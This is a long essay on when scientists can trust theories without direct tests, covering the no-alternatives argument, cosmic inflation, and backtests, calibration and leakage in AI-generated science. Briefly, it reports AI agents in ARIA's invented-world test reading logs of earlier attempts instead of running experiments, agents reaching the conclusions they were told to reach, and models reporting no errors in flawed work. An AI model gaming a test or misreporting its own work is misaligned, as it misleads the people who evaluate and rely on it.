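To get an idea of the size of the effect, suppose a theory has either no possible rivals or four, and the probability of no rivals is 25 percent. If there are no rivals, the theory is certainly right. If there are four, it is one of five equally good candidates, so it has a 20 percent chance of being right. Its overall probability of being right is 0.25 + 0.75 × 0.2 = 0.40.

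Scientists then search for rivals and find none. This result is certain if there are no rivals, but if there are four, its probability depends on how hard the problem is. Suppose the problem is equally likely to be manageable or very hard. The search misses all four rivals 10 percent of the time if the problem is manageable and 90 percent of the time if it is very hard, so on average it misses them half the time. The likelihood ratio for no rivals is 1 / 0.5 = 2, which doubles the odds that there are none to 2 to 3, or a probability of 40 percent. The theory's probability becomes 0.4 + 0.6 × 0.2 = 0.52.

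| What people assume before the search | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| 25% chance of no rivals, difficulty unknown | 40% | 52% |
| 25% chance of no rivals, problem manageable | 40% | 82% |
| 25% chance of no rivals, problem very hard | 40% | 42% |
| 1% chance of no rivals, difficulty unknown | 21% | 22% |

In the first case, the failed search also raises the probability that the problem is very hard from 50 to 74 percent, so it supports that hypothesis more than it supports the theory. Dawid and colleagues recognize that this can happen and that it limits what a failed search can show by itself. Their proof assumes that the difficulty of the problem is independent of the number of rivals, but *A note on "The no alternatives argument"* (2014) proved a more general version without that assumption.

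Menon (2018) objects in *On the viability of the No Alternatives Argument* that the theorem guarantees an increase in probability, but the increase can be too small to matter, as the last row illustrates. Dawid (2021) replies in *Does the No Alternatives Argument need Gerrymandering to Be Significant?* that people in a successful field can reasonably start with beliefs that make the increase significant. This reply depends on the field's record, so the no-alternatives argument can provide little support for a theory until people have examined that record.

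van Basshuysen (2015), in *Dawid et al.’s no alternatives argument*, objects that the proof will not convince an empiricist who doesn't already accept this kind of evidence. Such a person could refuse to put any probability on the number of theories that nobody has thought of, and then the calculation cannot start. But scientists who trust the predictions of a well-tested theory are already betting that no unknown rival will do better, so the refusal is hard to maintain consistently.

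### Rivals that nobody has thought of

The philosopher Kyle Stanford argues that scientists who can think of only one good theory should expect that others exist, because scientists in almost every science have repeatedly failed to think of theories that fit their evidence equally well. In 1800, for example, physicists knew of no serious competitor to Newton's theory of gravity. General relativity would have fitted all their measurements just as well, but nobody could have imagined it then.

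Oriti (2017), in *No alternative to proliferation*, points out that Stanford and Dawid draw opposite conclusions from the record of science. Stanford counts how often a rival theory turned up later, and Dawid counts how often the trusted theory passed its next tests. Both can be right about the same theory. Newton's theory had a rival that was still unknown, yet it went on making accurate predictions for most purposes.

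Dawid's definition of viability takes advantage of this. He counts only rivals that experiments within a stated range could tell apart, so a rival that differs only outside that range doesn't weaken the claim that a theory is viable. This is a good answer for modest claims, but it helps much less in quantum gravity, where physicists want to know what happens at the Planck scale, which is where the rivals may differ most.

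Rovelli, who works on loop quantum gravity, adds that physicists always make assumptions when they search for theories. String theorists and loop theorists each call their own theory the only viable one, and each group is right if its assumptions are correct. String theorists want one theory of all the forces, while loop theorists set out to apply quantum mechanics to space and time without assuming a fixed background. A failed search for alternatives therefore supports a theory only as far as people have reason to trust the assumptions that guided the search.

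### Whether a community gains by looking in one place

Oriti worries mainly about how the no-alternatives argument affects a research community. In his experience as a quantum gravity theorist, there are always other ideas. When people say there is no alternative, they usually mean that they have judged the others too undeveloped or too far from what they want. The apparent lack of alternatives is a result of those judgments. If people treat it as further evidence for the favored theory, they strengthen the consensus without examining the reasons behind it. Oriti wants scientists to put more effort into developing rival theories, especially when experiments are scarce.

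There is some evidence that physicists use Dawid's work to defend a consensus. *String theory, Einstein, and the identity of physics* (van Dongen, 2021) reports that the Nobel laureate David Gross endorsed Dawid's book at a 2014 string theory conference, in response to critics who said the theory lacked a connection to experiment. Van Dongen, a historian, also doubts that any formal procedure can settle such disputes. He follows Thomas Kuhn, who held that scientists weigh the virtues of competing theories much as people weigh moral values.

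Dawid (2020) replies to his critics in *Meta-Empirical Confirmation* that his account favors work on alternatives. The worked example supports him. If people neglect rival theories, a search will probably miss them, so its failure is only weak evidence that none exist. In the third row of the table, the theory gains only two percentage points. But a community can easily overestimate how hard it has searched, and outsiders may not know enough to correct the estimate.

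The field's record can also mislead people. Oriti notes that listing trusted theories that succeeded is not enough, because people also need to know how many trusted theories failed. They must also show that indirect evidence was the main reason for the trust. The philosopher Cristin Chall argues that the Standard Model's successes do not support string theory, because any successor to the Standard Model has to reproduce them. Wolf reports Dawid's reply that the evidence is the research program's success, which neither theory predicts.

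People who rely on these arguments also have to count the evidence against a theory. Rovelli recalls that string theorists once expected to calculate the constants of the Standard Model from first principles, and that their theory seemed to imply a cosmological constant with the wrong sign. They also expected to see supersymmetric particles at the Large Hadron Collider. Success on any of these would have raised the theory's probability, so each failure should lower it. Yet in 2016 the string theorist Joe Polchinski put the probability that string theory is correct at 98.5 percent. Dawid's arguments do not justify a figure that high, and he does not claim that they do.

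### Cosmic inflation as a test case

According to the theory of cosmic inflation, the universe expanded enormously in a tiny fraction of its first second. In February 2017 the cosmologists Anna Ijjas, Paul Steinhardt and Abraham Loeb wrote in Scientific American that no data supported inflation and that its defenders had revised it so much that it could no longer be tested. Alan Guth, one of the theory's inventors, and 32 co-signers replied that several of its main predictions had come true.

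Part of the disagreement is about what the theory is. One survey counted 74 versions of its simplest form alone. They share some predictions, such as that space is nearly flat, and satellite data closely match these. Many versions also predict detectable gravitational waves from the early universe. Astronomers had not found any by 2020, which counted against many of the simplest versions but left others viable. Dawid and McCoy, in *Testability and Viability*, think Guth's side successfully defended the theory as scientific, but that the theory's critics identified a real problem about how much to trust it.

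Wolf applied Dawid's three arguments to inflation and got a mixed result. Inflation's unexpected explanations are impressive. Guth was studying a particle physics question when he realized that rapid expansion would solve two old puzzles about the universe. One was why the faint radiation left over from the big bang has the same temperature in every direction, to about one part in 100,000, even though distant regions had never been in contact in the older model. The other was why space is flat. Physicists then found that inflation would stretch tiny quantum fluctuations into the seeds of galaxies, and later measurements matched the statistical pattern this would produce.

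The no-alternatives argument is premature because some cosmologists are developing "bouncing" models, in which the universe contracted before it expanded. These models also produce a flat, uniform universe. Many become unstable at the bounce unless theorists modify gravity, and some need an extra field, but they explain more easily than inflation does why nobody has seen the gravitational waves. Most cosmologists prefer inflation, but Wolf doesn't think their preference shows that the search for alternatives has failed.

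Wolf objects most strongly to the argument from track record. Dawid and McCoy point to the successes of particle physics and general relativity, the two fields that inflation grew out of. But particle physicists needed something like the Higgs mechanism to make the Standard Model consistent with observations, and gravitational waves follow directly from general relativity. Inflation is different because the older big bang model fits the same observations if the universe started out flat and uniform. Inflation explains more, which Wolf considers an excellent reason to pursue it but not yet a reason for strong belief.

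By contrast, McCoy (2018) argues in *Epistemic Justification and Methodological Luck in Inflationary Cosmology* that solving explanatory problems is a reliable way to make progress, and that it justified inflation even before the theory's new predictions came true. But one success is weak support for a general method unless we also know how many theories solved such problems and then failed. Better data could strengthen the case for inflation. Wolf says that gravitational waves with the right properties would be very hard to explain without inflation, and would probably eliminate its main competitors too.

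### When the theorist is an AI system

AI could strengthen the no-alternatives argument, because an AI system can look for rivals far more widely than people can. Dawid and colleagues already treat computing resources as a factor in whether a search succeeds. Suppose an AI search in the earlier example would miss all four rivals only 2 percent of the time. If it finds nothing, the theory's probability rises from 40 percent to about 95 percent.

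That figure depends on the 2 percent being right, which a large number of attempts does not guarantee. A thousand copies of one model have learned from the same papers and may all overlook the same idea. If there is a 30 percent chance of a shared blind spot that hides all four rivals, the theory's probability cannot rise above about 62 percent, however many copies search. A system defending its own theory is also a poor choice for the search, given how readily Fa and Culjak's two agents reached the conclusions they had been told to reach. It would be better to use a different system and reward it for every serious rival it finds.

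People can estimate how many rival explanations a search has missed by using a method that ecologists use to count animals. Suppose two AI systems search separately and each finds ten rivals, five of which are the same. The second system found half of the first system's rivals, so it probably found about half of them all. That suggests there are about twenty in total, of which the two systems have found fifteen. The findings of systems with similar training will overlap more than those of independent systems would, so the true total is probably higher.

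A wide search may also defeat the argument by finding rival theories. If AI systems can easily produce workable rivals, scientists will be able to defend fewer theories on the grounds that they have none. Some of those rivals will be trivial variations, and experts will have to decide which ones count. But a theory with several serious competitors was less secure than it looked, and it is useful to learn this before building an expensive experiment.

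AI weakens the argument from unexpected explanation. When Guth noticed that inflation solved the flatness problem, people could check what he had been working on. A language model is trained on text about nearly every well-known puzzle in physics, so it is hard to show that its theory explains a puzzle it wasn't built to explain. For example, Strominger and Vafa's result made the entropy formula a standard target for theories of quantum gravity, so it is not surprising that Chandrasekaran's theory yields the formula.

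An unexpected explanation can still count as evidence if the theory cannot be adjusted to fit. Once the theory has solved its original problem, researchers could publish it with every assumption and constant fixed, and let other people work out what else it explains. They would still have to answer Farmer's questions about the training data and the number of theories tried.

The field's record is also harder to apply to an AI system's theories. The theories behind Dawid's examples came from people who worked on each one for years and dropped most of their ideas before publishing. If particle physicists' theories have usually succeeded, that may be partly because the physicists chose them carefully. An AI system that proposes thousands of theories using the same principles may not have chosen as carefully, so people can't assume its theories will succeed as often. They would need to know how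 often that system's own proposals have been right.

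## The view that a system's record on testable questions earns trust on untestable ones

On this view, if an AI system has usually been right when scientists could check its answers, people can trust it to usually be right when they cannot. A nurse similarly takes a new patient's temperature without checking the thermometer against a second one, because it has been right before. Dawid makes a similar argument from the past success of a whole field, but people can test a single AI system directly and as often as they like.

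The main objection to this argument is that a method can work where people can check it and fail where they can't. This objection is at least four centuries old. In 1610 Galileo announced that his telescope showed four moons circling Jupiter. Anyone could check the telescope on Earth by looking at a distant building and then walking over to it, but nobody could check it that way for Jupiter. Martin Horky, who tried the telescope in Bologna that April, wrote to the astronomer Johannes Kepler that it worked wonderfully on Earth but deceived people when they pointed it at the sky, where it made single stars look double. Horky was wrong about the moons, but he had a point, because success with buildings did not by itself show that people could trust the telescope with planets.

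### AlphaFold's blind tests

AlphaFold, a Google DeepMind system, has one of the best records of any AI system in science. A protein is a chain of amino acids that folds into a particular shape, and AlphaFold predicts the shape from the order of the amino acids. Measuring one shape in a laboratory can take months or years. Since 1994 biologists have held a prediction contest called CASP every two years. The organizers collect proteins whose shapes laboratories have measured, or are about to measure, but have not published. Teams submit their predictions, and independent assessors compare them with the measurements. In 2020 AlphaFold's median score was 92.4 out of 100, and the organizers regard a score of about 90 as comparable to a laboratory measurement.

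The contest is a good test because no team could look up the answers or adjust its predictions after seeing them. Its questions were also the kind biologists wanted AlphaFold to answer. DeepMind has since released predicted shapes for about 200 million proteins, roughly a thousand for every one that laboratories had measured by then. It would be unreasonable to ignore all of these predictions until someone measures the proteins. AlphaFold also gives a confidence score for each part of a shape, so biologists know which parts to doubt.

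Even this record has limits, because CASP can only use proteins that laboratories can measure, and most of those have one stable shape. In 2022 Devlina Chakravarty and Lauren Porter tested AlphaFold on 98 proteins that switch between two stable shapes. In 94 percent of the predictions, AlphaFold found only one of the two shapes. Its confidence scores were moderate to high for 74 percent of the amino acids in the parts that switch, so they gave little warning that a shape was missing.

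AlphaFold's record also shows only that it can predict protein shapes, not that it can explain them. *Can AI Follow in Einstein's Footsteps?* (Shalyt, Regev and colleagues, 2026) describes it as a system that predicts very accurately without an explicit theory. Many untested claims, including those about quantum gravity, are theories. To judge whether an AI system's theories deserve trust, people need to know how its earlier theories held up when tested.

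### A backtest of 2,856 theories

Nobody runs a contest like CASP for theories, so researchers mostly use backtesting. A system makes predictions from knowledge up to a past date, and researchers score them against later findings. *Generating Literature-Driven Scientific Theories at Scale* (Jansen, Clark and colleagues, 2026) did this for Theorizer, a system that writes theories from research papers.

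The researchers started from 50 papers on AI and language processing and had a model write two research questions about each. For each question, Theorizer looked for up to 100 relevant papers, extracted their findings, and had OpenAI's GPT-4.1 write theories to explain them. For comparison, GPT-4.1 also wrote theories without being given the papers. With both methods, the researchers asked for accurate theories in some runs and novel ones in others. The runs produced 2,856 theories and used 13,744 papers as source material. Most theories contained one or two laws, such as a claim that one thing increases another under certain conditions.

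Theorizer could use papers published up to June 2025, and the test used papers from the following six months. A language model turned each law into about five predictions and described what experiment would test each one. Claude Sonnet 4.5 then judged whether each of 4,554 later papers supported a prediction, contradicted it or had no bearing on it. A law's precision is the share of relevant evidence that supported it, averaged over its predictions.

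| How the model wrote the laws | Precision | Laws with any later evidence | Model's own estimate that a law is true |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aiming for accuracy, with papers | 0.90 | 0.51 | 0.83 |
| Aiming for accuracy, from memory | 0.88 | 0.45 | 0.79 |
| Aiming for novelty, with papers | 0.61 | 0.16 | 0.76 |
| Aiming for novelty, from memory | 0.34 | 0.04 | 0.67 |

The precision of 0.90 is high, but the model did almost as well from memory, so many of these laws may have been close to what AI researchers already believed. Jansen and colleagues also note that scientists often leave negative results unpublished, which makes contradicting evidence harder to find. Language models also did all the scoring. When a human expert examined the discoveries of an earlier system, CodeScientist, only 30 percent passed a review of the code and a replication.

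The novel laws matter more here because untested claims seldom restate what people already know. Reading the papers raised precision from 0.34 to 0.61. The lower figure is uncertain, though, because only 34 of the laws in that group had any later evidence, from an average of 1.4 papers each.

Most of the novel laws had no later evidence, including 84 percent of those written with papers. As a rough calculation, suppose that 61 percent of the tested laws in this group are true. Then the share of the whole group that is true could be anywhere from about 10 percent, if all the untested laws are false, to 94 percent, if they are all true. The backtest cannot narrow this range unless the tested laws resemble the untested ones. Researchers may well have tested the less surprising laws first, in which case the untested ones are probably less likely to be true.

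These laws are also much easier to test than most of the claims at issue here. An AI researcher could test many of them in a few weeks, and the evidence is missing only because nobody happened to do so in those six months.

### Confidence on familiar and unfamiliar questions

A source that is often wrong can still be useful if its confidence is a good guide to when it is wrong. Calibration is agreement between how confident a source is and how often it is right. For example, a weather forecaster is well calibrated if it rains on about 70 percent of the days for which they forecast a 70 percent chance of rain. If an AI system were well calibrated on untested claims, people could use its probabilities.

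Theorizer's results are discouraging. The model's estimates of precision were slightly too low for accuracy-focused laws but too high for novelty-focused ones, by 15 percentage points with papers and 33 points without. Among the laws written with papers, precision was 29 points lower for the novelty-focused group than for the accuracy-focused group, but the model's estimate was only 7 points lower. Someone who had checked the estimates only on accuracy-focused laws would have concluded that they were too low, and raising the estimates for novelty-focused laws to correct for this would have made them worse.

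These figures have two limitations. Precision covers only the laws that later papers tested, and the untested ones could have held up more often. An average also doesn't show whether the model gave higher estimates to the laws that held up, which is what people would most want to know.

Wu, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Scientific reasoning does not reliably translate into scientific forecasting in frontier AI*, measured calibration more directly. They turned 4,760 scientific results from January 2024 to March 2026 into questions for six models. Some questions asked which of four approaches would solve a problem. Others asked whether a result would appear by a certain date, and many of these altered the result so that the right answer was no.

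On results from after its training data ended, GPT-5.4 picked the right approach 79 percent of the time, compared with 25 percent for guessing. The average gap between its confidence and its accuracy on these questions was only about 3 percentage points. But on yes-or-no questions about the same discoveries, it was right 49 percent of the time, about the same as a coin toss, and all six models were overconfident, with average gaps of 16 to 31 points. A good record on one kind of question did not carry over to the other.

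The yes-or-no questions partly test timing as well as scientific judgment, because a true result may not appear by the deadline. GPT-5.4 gave this as its reason for answering no to a question about opioid drugs. Still, when Wu and colleagues gave people and an older model, GPT-4o, the same background material on 100 results in AI research, the people were right 73 percent of the time and the model 52.5 percent. The people were supposed to skip any result they recognized, but they may have half remembered some. OpenAI and other developers have since released much stronger models, which may do better, but people would need to test them on both kinds of question to find out.

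### How later knowledge gets into a test

A backtest is useless if the system's training text reveals the answers, which can happen even when the text doesn't contain the questions. *Temporal Leakage in LLM Backtesting* (2026) uses the example of a question about whether a country will enter a recession by the end of 2023. Suppose the forecast should use only what people knew at the start of that year, but the model's training text runs to 2025. Later articles about unemployment or government budgets would reflect any recession. The paper treats the later state of the world as a common cause of the outcome and the text, much like a confounder. The model can then appear to be forecasting when it is partly recalling information from later text.

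Restricting what a system can search does not solve this. *IdeaScientist* (2026), which tests a system for proposing research ideas, limits searches to papers from before January 1, 2026. To check whether models remembered later papers, the researchers asked five models to describe ten of them from their titles alone. But a model could have learned a paper's main idea without being able to connect it to the title, and *IdeaScientist* still lists memory as a limitation. Theorizer's test was safer from this problem because GPT-4.1's training data ended about a year before the first test papers came out.

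Another solution is to ask the system about a result that its discoverers have not yet published. In early 2025 the microbiologist José Penadés and colleagues at Imperial College London tried this with Google's AI co-scientist, a set of agents that propose and rank hypotheses. The group studied pieces of DNA that spread between very different species of bacteria. Each piece makes its own protein shell but needs a tail from a virus to get into a new cell, and each virus's tail fits only certain bacteria. After years of work, the group had found that the DNA can use tails from many different viruses. They gave the co-scientist a short description of the puzzle, and within two days it returned five hypotheses with the correct one ranked first. Penadés was so surprised that he asked Google whether the system had access to his computer, which it did not.

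New Scientist then reported that the co-scientist had received a 2023 paper by the same group, which described how this family of DNA takes tails from viruses. The group thought at the time that the DNA could take tails only from viruses in the same cell. The remaining step was to drop that restriction, which the system may have done by overlooking it. Penadés agreed that all the pieces had already been published and said that the system had put them together.

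Combining published findings correctly is valuable, and scientists often fail to do it. Even the group that wrote the 2023 paper needed more work to reach the answer. But the test gives much less reason to trust the co-scientist on a question when nobody has published the findings needed to answer it. The test also covered only one question, so it cannot show how often the system is right.

### Models that know only the past

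Researchers can also try to keep later knowledge out by training a model only on old text. In February 2026 Demis Hassabis, who leads Google DeepMind, proposed what people call an Einstein test: training a model on what people knew in 1911 to see whether it could discover general relativity, as Einstein did by 1915. Another version would stop at 1905, just before special relativity. A model that passed would have found a theory without most of the evidence that later supported it, which is close to what people want to know about untested claims.

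So far the results are modest. Michael Hla, an independent researcher, trained a model called Machina Mirabilis on text from before 1900, then described to it some of the observations that later led to quantum mechanics and relativity. According to Science and Technology Daily, a Chinese newspaper, the model once suggested that light breaks up into many separate pulses, which is close to Einstein's idea that light comes in discrete packets. But it did not develop the idea, and it usually imitated the language of old physics books.

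In *Introducing talkie*, Levine, Duvenaud and Radford (2026) describe a larger model, Talkie-1930, that they trained on English text from before 1931. They want to see whether models like it can arrive at later inventions, such as the helicopter or Alan Turing's theoretical computer. As a first step, they measured how surprising nearly 5,000 events from the New York Times were to the model. The measured surprise rose for events after 1930, especially those of the 1950s and 1960s, and then leveled off.

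Talkie's own predictions were poor. The Decoder's *Here is what an LLM that knows nothing after 1930* reports that its answer rated a second world war as unlikely, though it included a warning about tensions in Europe and between China and Japan. Talkie also predicted that steamships would cross between London and New York in ten days in 2026. Ocean liners were already crossing the Atlantic in about half that time in 1930, so Talkie seems to have been repeating older books rather than forecasting.

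Even these models contain information from after the period their training data was meant to cover. Talkie can name laws that Franklin Roosevelt signed as president, and it has information about the United Nations. Such information can enter the training data when an old book has a modern introduction or a library has recorded the wrong date. Luo, Shinnick and colleagues (2026), in *A Language Model from 1913*, found a subtler cause in their own data. Libraries often date a journal by the year it began, so a journal founded before 1913 could bring in volumes published decades later. They traced their model's knowledge of the 1964 Civil Rights Act to this error.

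Luo and colleagues asked several historical models about events after their cutoff dates, and each model's answers showed knowledge of fewer than 1 percent of them. That is encouraging, but the models also did badly on events before their cutoffs. Talkie did best, and it gave the right year and correct details for only about a third of those events. A model that cannot recall most of what it was trained on may also fail to recall later material that leaked into its training data. A low average is also not enough for an Einstein test, because one leaked passage about relativity could give the answer away.

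The people running the test can also reveal part of the answer. Hla told Machina Mirabilis about the elevator thought experiment, in which a person in a closed elevator cannot tell gravity from acceleration. Einstein had to come up with that himself, and it was one of the most important steps toward general relativity. Even with a carefully neutral question, testers reveal which of the many puzzles of 1900 is worth studying.

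A historical model's failure, though, would be weak evidence about the best modern systems. Talkie has 13 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers a model learns) and learned from scanned pages full of errors. Its developers estimate that they could collect over a trillion tokens of old text, enough for a model about as capable as the original ChatGPT of 2022. There may not be enough writing from before 1911 to train a model as capable as today's best and give it Einstein's test.

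### Worlds with invented laws

Testing an AI in an invented world avoids the problem of old text, because nobody has written about that world's laws. ARIA, a British research funding agency, reports a test of this kind in *Can an AI Scientist really discover knowledge?* (2026). It built five simulated worlds, one each for chemistry, ecology, genetics, physics, and cause and effect. Each had about five laws unlike those on Earth. An AI agent had up to 24 hours to work them out by running experiments with three to six simulated instruments.

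The results varied a lot by field. GPT-5.5 found all five laws in the chemistry world, while Gemini 3.5 Flash found two. In the world of cause and effect, Gemini found every law and GPT-5.5 missed one. Neither found more than three of the five in ecology, genetics or physics. Someone who had seen only GPT-5.5's chemistry result would have greatly overestimated how well it would do in genetics.

Newer models did much better than older ones, which is good evidence that AI systems can discover laws they have never read about. The results are less useful for judging how far to trust those systems. ARIA counted each model's best run out of three and did not penalize false laws, so a model could get full marks by proposing five true laws and twenty false ones. The scores therefore don't show what share of a model's claims are true, which a person needs to know when deciding whether to believe one.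 In early runs, some agents found and read the logs of previous attempts instead of doing the experiments, until ARIA blocked their access.

Zhang (2026), in *Testing Frontier Large Language Models' Physics Literacy in Parallel Physical Worlds*, looked at how models go wrong when the laws are unfamiliar. In one world, force was proportional to an object's speed rather than its acceleration. A second followed Aristotle's physics, and a third, Decay World, had new laws in four areas. Claude Opus 4.7, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro read short descriptions of what happens in a world, worked out rules and used them to predict new cases. They passed 6 of 15 runs in each of the first two worlds and none of 15 in Decay World.

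In Decay World the models almost always predicted the right direction of change, but they often got the amount wrong because they reverted to a formula from real physics. This error is worrying for claims about conditions where the known laws may fail, such as those at the Planck scale, because the answer would look reasonable to anyone who knew ordinary physics. In at least two-thirds of the runs that contained an error, the model reviewed its work and reported no errors.

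### Why testable questions can mislead

If a system answers 300 out of 300 questions correctly, a statistician can say with 95 percent confidence that its error rate is below about 1 percent. But this holds only for new questions drawn at random from the same group as the 300, and that group by definition excludes untestable questions.

Untestable questions also differ from testable ones in ways that probably make them harder for AI. Scientists have more data on things they can measure, so a system's training includes more about those things. Developers can use test results to find and fix a system's errors, but they have no such results for untestable questions. People often cannot measure something because it is extremely small or far away, and familiar laws may not apply under those conditions.

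A system can even have an excellent record while being wrong about how things work. Sendhil Mullainathan, a computer scientist at MIT, and colleagues trained a model on the orbits of simulated planets that obeyed Newton's laws. The model learned to predict the orbits accurately, but when the researchers examined the forces it implied, they found a different law of gravity for each planetary system, and all of those laws were wrong (also described in Science and Technology Daily). Anyone who trusted the model on gravity because it predicted orbits well would have been misled.

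Human theories can also make correct predictions while being wrong about the underlying mechanism. Shalyt and colleagues note that Euclid and Ptolemy gave useful quantitative accounts of light while misunderstanding how vision works. Both thought that rays travel from the eye to the object. Their geometry still worked because a straight line is the same in both directions, so successful predictions about the angle of a ray could not have exposed the mistake.

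A short calculation shows how much depends on whether the record carries over. Let *r* be the share of testable questions that a system gets right, *c* the chance that this record carries over to the new kind of question, and *b* the share of its new claims that would be true if it does not. Then

P(the claim is true) = *c* × *r* + (1 − *c*) × *b*

Once a system has a good record on testable questions, people learn more from studying whether that record carries over to untestable ones than from adding to it. Suppose the system is right on 90 percent of testable questions (*r*), the chance that this record carries over is 25 percent (*c*), and the claim has a 10 percent chance of being true if it doesn't (*b*). Overall, the claim has a 30 percent chance of being true. Raising *r* to 98 percent increases that only to 32 percent. With *r* still at 90 percent, new evidence that raises *c* to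 50 percent increases it to 50 percent.

The same reasoning applies to Chandrasekaran's theory of gravity. GPT-6 Astra's record on unpublished physics problems is a good reason to expect most of its calculations in the preprint to be right. But it provides very little evidence about the theory's assumptions, which nobody can yet test.

### What would show that a record carries over

The best evidence would come from claims that nobody could test when the system made them but that people can test now. Each new telescope or particle detector makes some claims testable for the first time. Before the instrument starts work, an AI system could state what it expects the instrument to find and how confident it is, and scientists could score the answers afterward. Several such rounds would give people a record on questions that were once untestable. That record would not cover claims that no instrument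 will ever test, but its questions would be far more like those claims than the questions in a backtest on six months of papers.

The difficulty is that a large instrument takes years to build, while developers replace their best models every few months. By the time it produces results, scientists will be using a different system, and they will have to decide whether the old system's record is a reason to trust the new one.

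Some evidence could come sooner. Many claims are possible but expensive to test, and a funder could choose a few of these at random and pay for the experiments. The choice has to be random because scientists tend to test the claims that look most promising or are easiest to check. If the system did as well on the random sample as on the questions scientists had chosen, that would be a good sign. Researchers could also sort questions by how far they are from anything in the system's training and see whether accuracy and calibration stay level as the distance grows. Theorizer's accuracy and calibration did not stay level.

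Another option is to test agents in invented worlds, whose builders know all the answers. A builder could remove an instrument so that the agent cannot measure some quantity, then ask about that quantity and score the answer. If agents did well across many different worlds, including some where the hidden quantity follows unfamiliar laws, that would be direct evidence that skill on testable questions extends to untestable ones. Some doubt would remain, because an invented world is much simpler than the real one.

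Galileo's critics had more to go on than the telescope's record on buildings. Other astronomers saw Jupiter's moons through their own telescopes, and in 1611 Kepler published an account of how lenses form images. The account applied to light from any distance, so it gave people a reason to expect the telescope to work on the sky. Nobody has a comparable account of why a language model gets scientific questions right. Without one, a system's good record is a reason to take its untested claim seriously, but people also need to examine the argument for the claim before believing it.

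## The view that people can check the reasoning when they cannot check the world

In 1638 Galileo published an argument that anyone could check without instruments or experiments. Followers of Aristotle held that heavier objects fall faster. Galileo imagined tying a light stone to a heavy one. The light stone should hold the heavy one back, so the pair should fall more slowly than the heavy stone alone. But the pair also weighs more than the heavy stone, so it should fall faster. Since the rule implies both, it cannot be right.

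On the last of the four views, people can examine an AI system's argument in the same way. They can find a mistake in a derivation even when nobody can build an instrument to test the conclusion. But checking the reasoning may not be enough. Galileo's argument refuted one rule, but it did not establish how fast stones actually fall.

### Checks that need no new measurement

Physicists routinely check, as Galileo did, whether a theory is consistent with itself. For example, the probabilities a theory gives for all possible results must add up to 100 percent. Its predictions must also not depend on choices physicists make for convenience, such as where they put zero on a map.

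A new theory has to agree with established theories wherever those have passed their tests. Relativity gives the energy of motion of an object with mass *m* and speed *v* as

*E* = *mc*² (1/√(1 − *v*²/*c*²) − 1)

where *c* is the speed of light. Newton's formula is ½*mv*². At 1 percent of the speed of light the two differ by less than 0.01 percent, so relativity passes. If a formula gave twice Newton's value at low speeds, people could reject it without a new experiment. But suppose an AI system proposed

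*E* = ½*mv*² / (1 − *v*²/*c*²)

This formula also agrees with Newton's to about 0.01 percent at 1 percent of the speed of light, but at half the speed of light it gives about 8 percent too much energy. People who could measure only slow objects could not tell from this check which formula was correct.

Units are easier to check, because both sides of a correct equation have the same ones. They can also be used to estimate the rough size of an effect. The constants for gravity (*G*), quantum effects (*ħ*) and the speed of light (*c*) combine to give a length in only one way, √(*ħG*/*c*³), apart from a numerical factor. This is the Planck length, and physicists calculated it without measuring anything that small. An ordinary microscope can show details of about 10⁻⁷ meters, nearly 28 powers of ten larger. If an AI system claimed that quantum gravity blurs the microscope's image, it would have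 to explain that gap. Checking units cannot catch a wrong factor of 2 or π, though, because pure numbers have no units.

People can also check a result by deriving it with a different method. Chandrasekaran's correction to the black hole entropy formula matches Sen's, which makes an algebra mistake less likely. But both calculations could depend on the same false assumption about gravity.

AI can do much of this work. Farmer, writing in Science 2.0, expects it to be good at checking whether an idea contradicts a proven result or known data.

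### What a computer-checked proof certifies

A proof in Lean shows that a conclusion follows from its assumptions. Someone could use Lean to prove Chandrasekaran's step from finitely many quantum states to finitely many possible areas, and nobody would need to check that step again. But the proof would not show whether real regions of space have finitely many states.

The same limit applies to one of the best-known AI proofs of 2026, OpenAI's computer-checked proof that the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow, can produce infinite speeds in a finite time. *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?* (Ansari, Sun and colleagues, 2026) cites it among recent advances on open mathematical questions. The proof is correct about the equations, but nobody expects water to behave this way. The equations treat a fluid as continuous, whereas water consists of molecules, so the equations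 would stop describing it accurately before its speed became infinite.

People also have to check exactly what a proof establishes. The Yang–Mills proof of October 2026 shows that a simplified version of the theory, without matter particles, exists mathematically. According to Head Topics, it does not show that the lightest particle in the theory has a mass greater than zero, which the Millennium Prize for this problem also requires. If a reader assumes that the proof covers both, checking it in Lean will not reveal the mistake.

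Vishnu Jejjala, a physicist at the University of the Witwatersrand, told Head Topics that the Yang–Mills problem suited AI because the theory was already known, a strategy for the proof existed, and a computer could check the answer line by line. In quantum gravity, people first have to choose the right physical principles. In *Some Notes on AI*, Woit writes that formal proof can protect mathematicians from being convinced by false AI arguments, but that it is generally not relevant to fundamental physics.

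Most arguments in theoretical physics mix equations with reasoning in ordinary language. Physicists seldom write them in a form that Lean can check, so they have to read the argument and judge whether each step makes sense. A paper from late 2025 shows how hard this can be.

### GPT-5's criterion for nonlinear quantum mechanics

In quantum mechanics, a system's state determines the probability of each possible measurement result. A mathematical object called the Hamiltonian determines how the state changes over time. In the standard theory, the Hamiltonian does not depend on the state, which makes the theory linear. In 1989 the physicist Steven Weinberg studied nonlinear versions, in which the Hamiltonian depends on the state. Experiments have found no sign of nonlinearity, but they cannot rule out an effect too small to detect. Physicists have therefore asked whether even a tiny amount of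 nonlinearity would conflict with relativity.

The physicist Stephen Hsu tested GPT-5 by asking it to summarize a paper he had co-written in 2014. GPT-5 did this well, then suggested a new line of research and wrote down the main equations. Hsu developed the idea in *Relativistic Covariance and Nonlinear Quantum Mechanics* (2025), which Physics Letters B published after peer review.

The idea relies on a basic feature of relativity. If two events are so far apart that light could not travel from one to the other in time, observers moving at different speeds can disagree about which came first, and none of them is wrong. Physicists can therefore divide spacetime into successive moments in many ways, and a theory should make the same predictions for all of them. In the 1940s Sin-Itiro Tomonaga and Julian Schwinger wrote an equation for how the state changes when someone moves the present forward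 slightly at a single point. GPT-5 proposed that moving it forward at point *x* and then at a distant point *y* should give the same state as doing so in the opposite order:

[*δ*/*δσ*(*x*), *δ*/*δσ*(*y*)] |Ψ⟩ = 0

Here |Ψ⟩ is the state, each *δ*/*δσ* is a small step forward at one point, and the square brackets mean the result of taking the two steps in one order minus the result of taking them in the other.

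Hsu applied this criterion to three nonlinear theories. In the first, Weinberg's type, the change at each point depends on the average value of some quantity at that same point. In the second, it also depends on averages at other points. The third, by David Kaplan and Surjeet Rajendran, uses averages from each point's past, so that no influence travels faster than light. Hsu said in the podcast episode *Theoretical Physics With Generative AI* that a referee's comments led to this third test.

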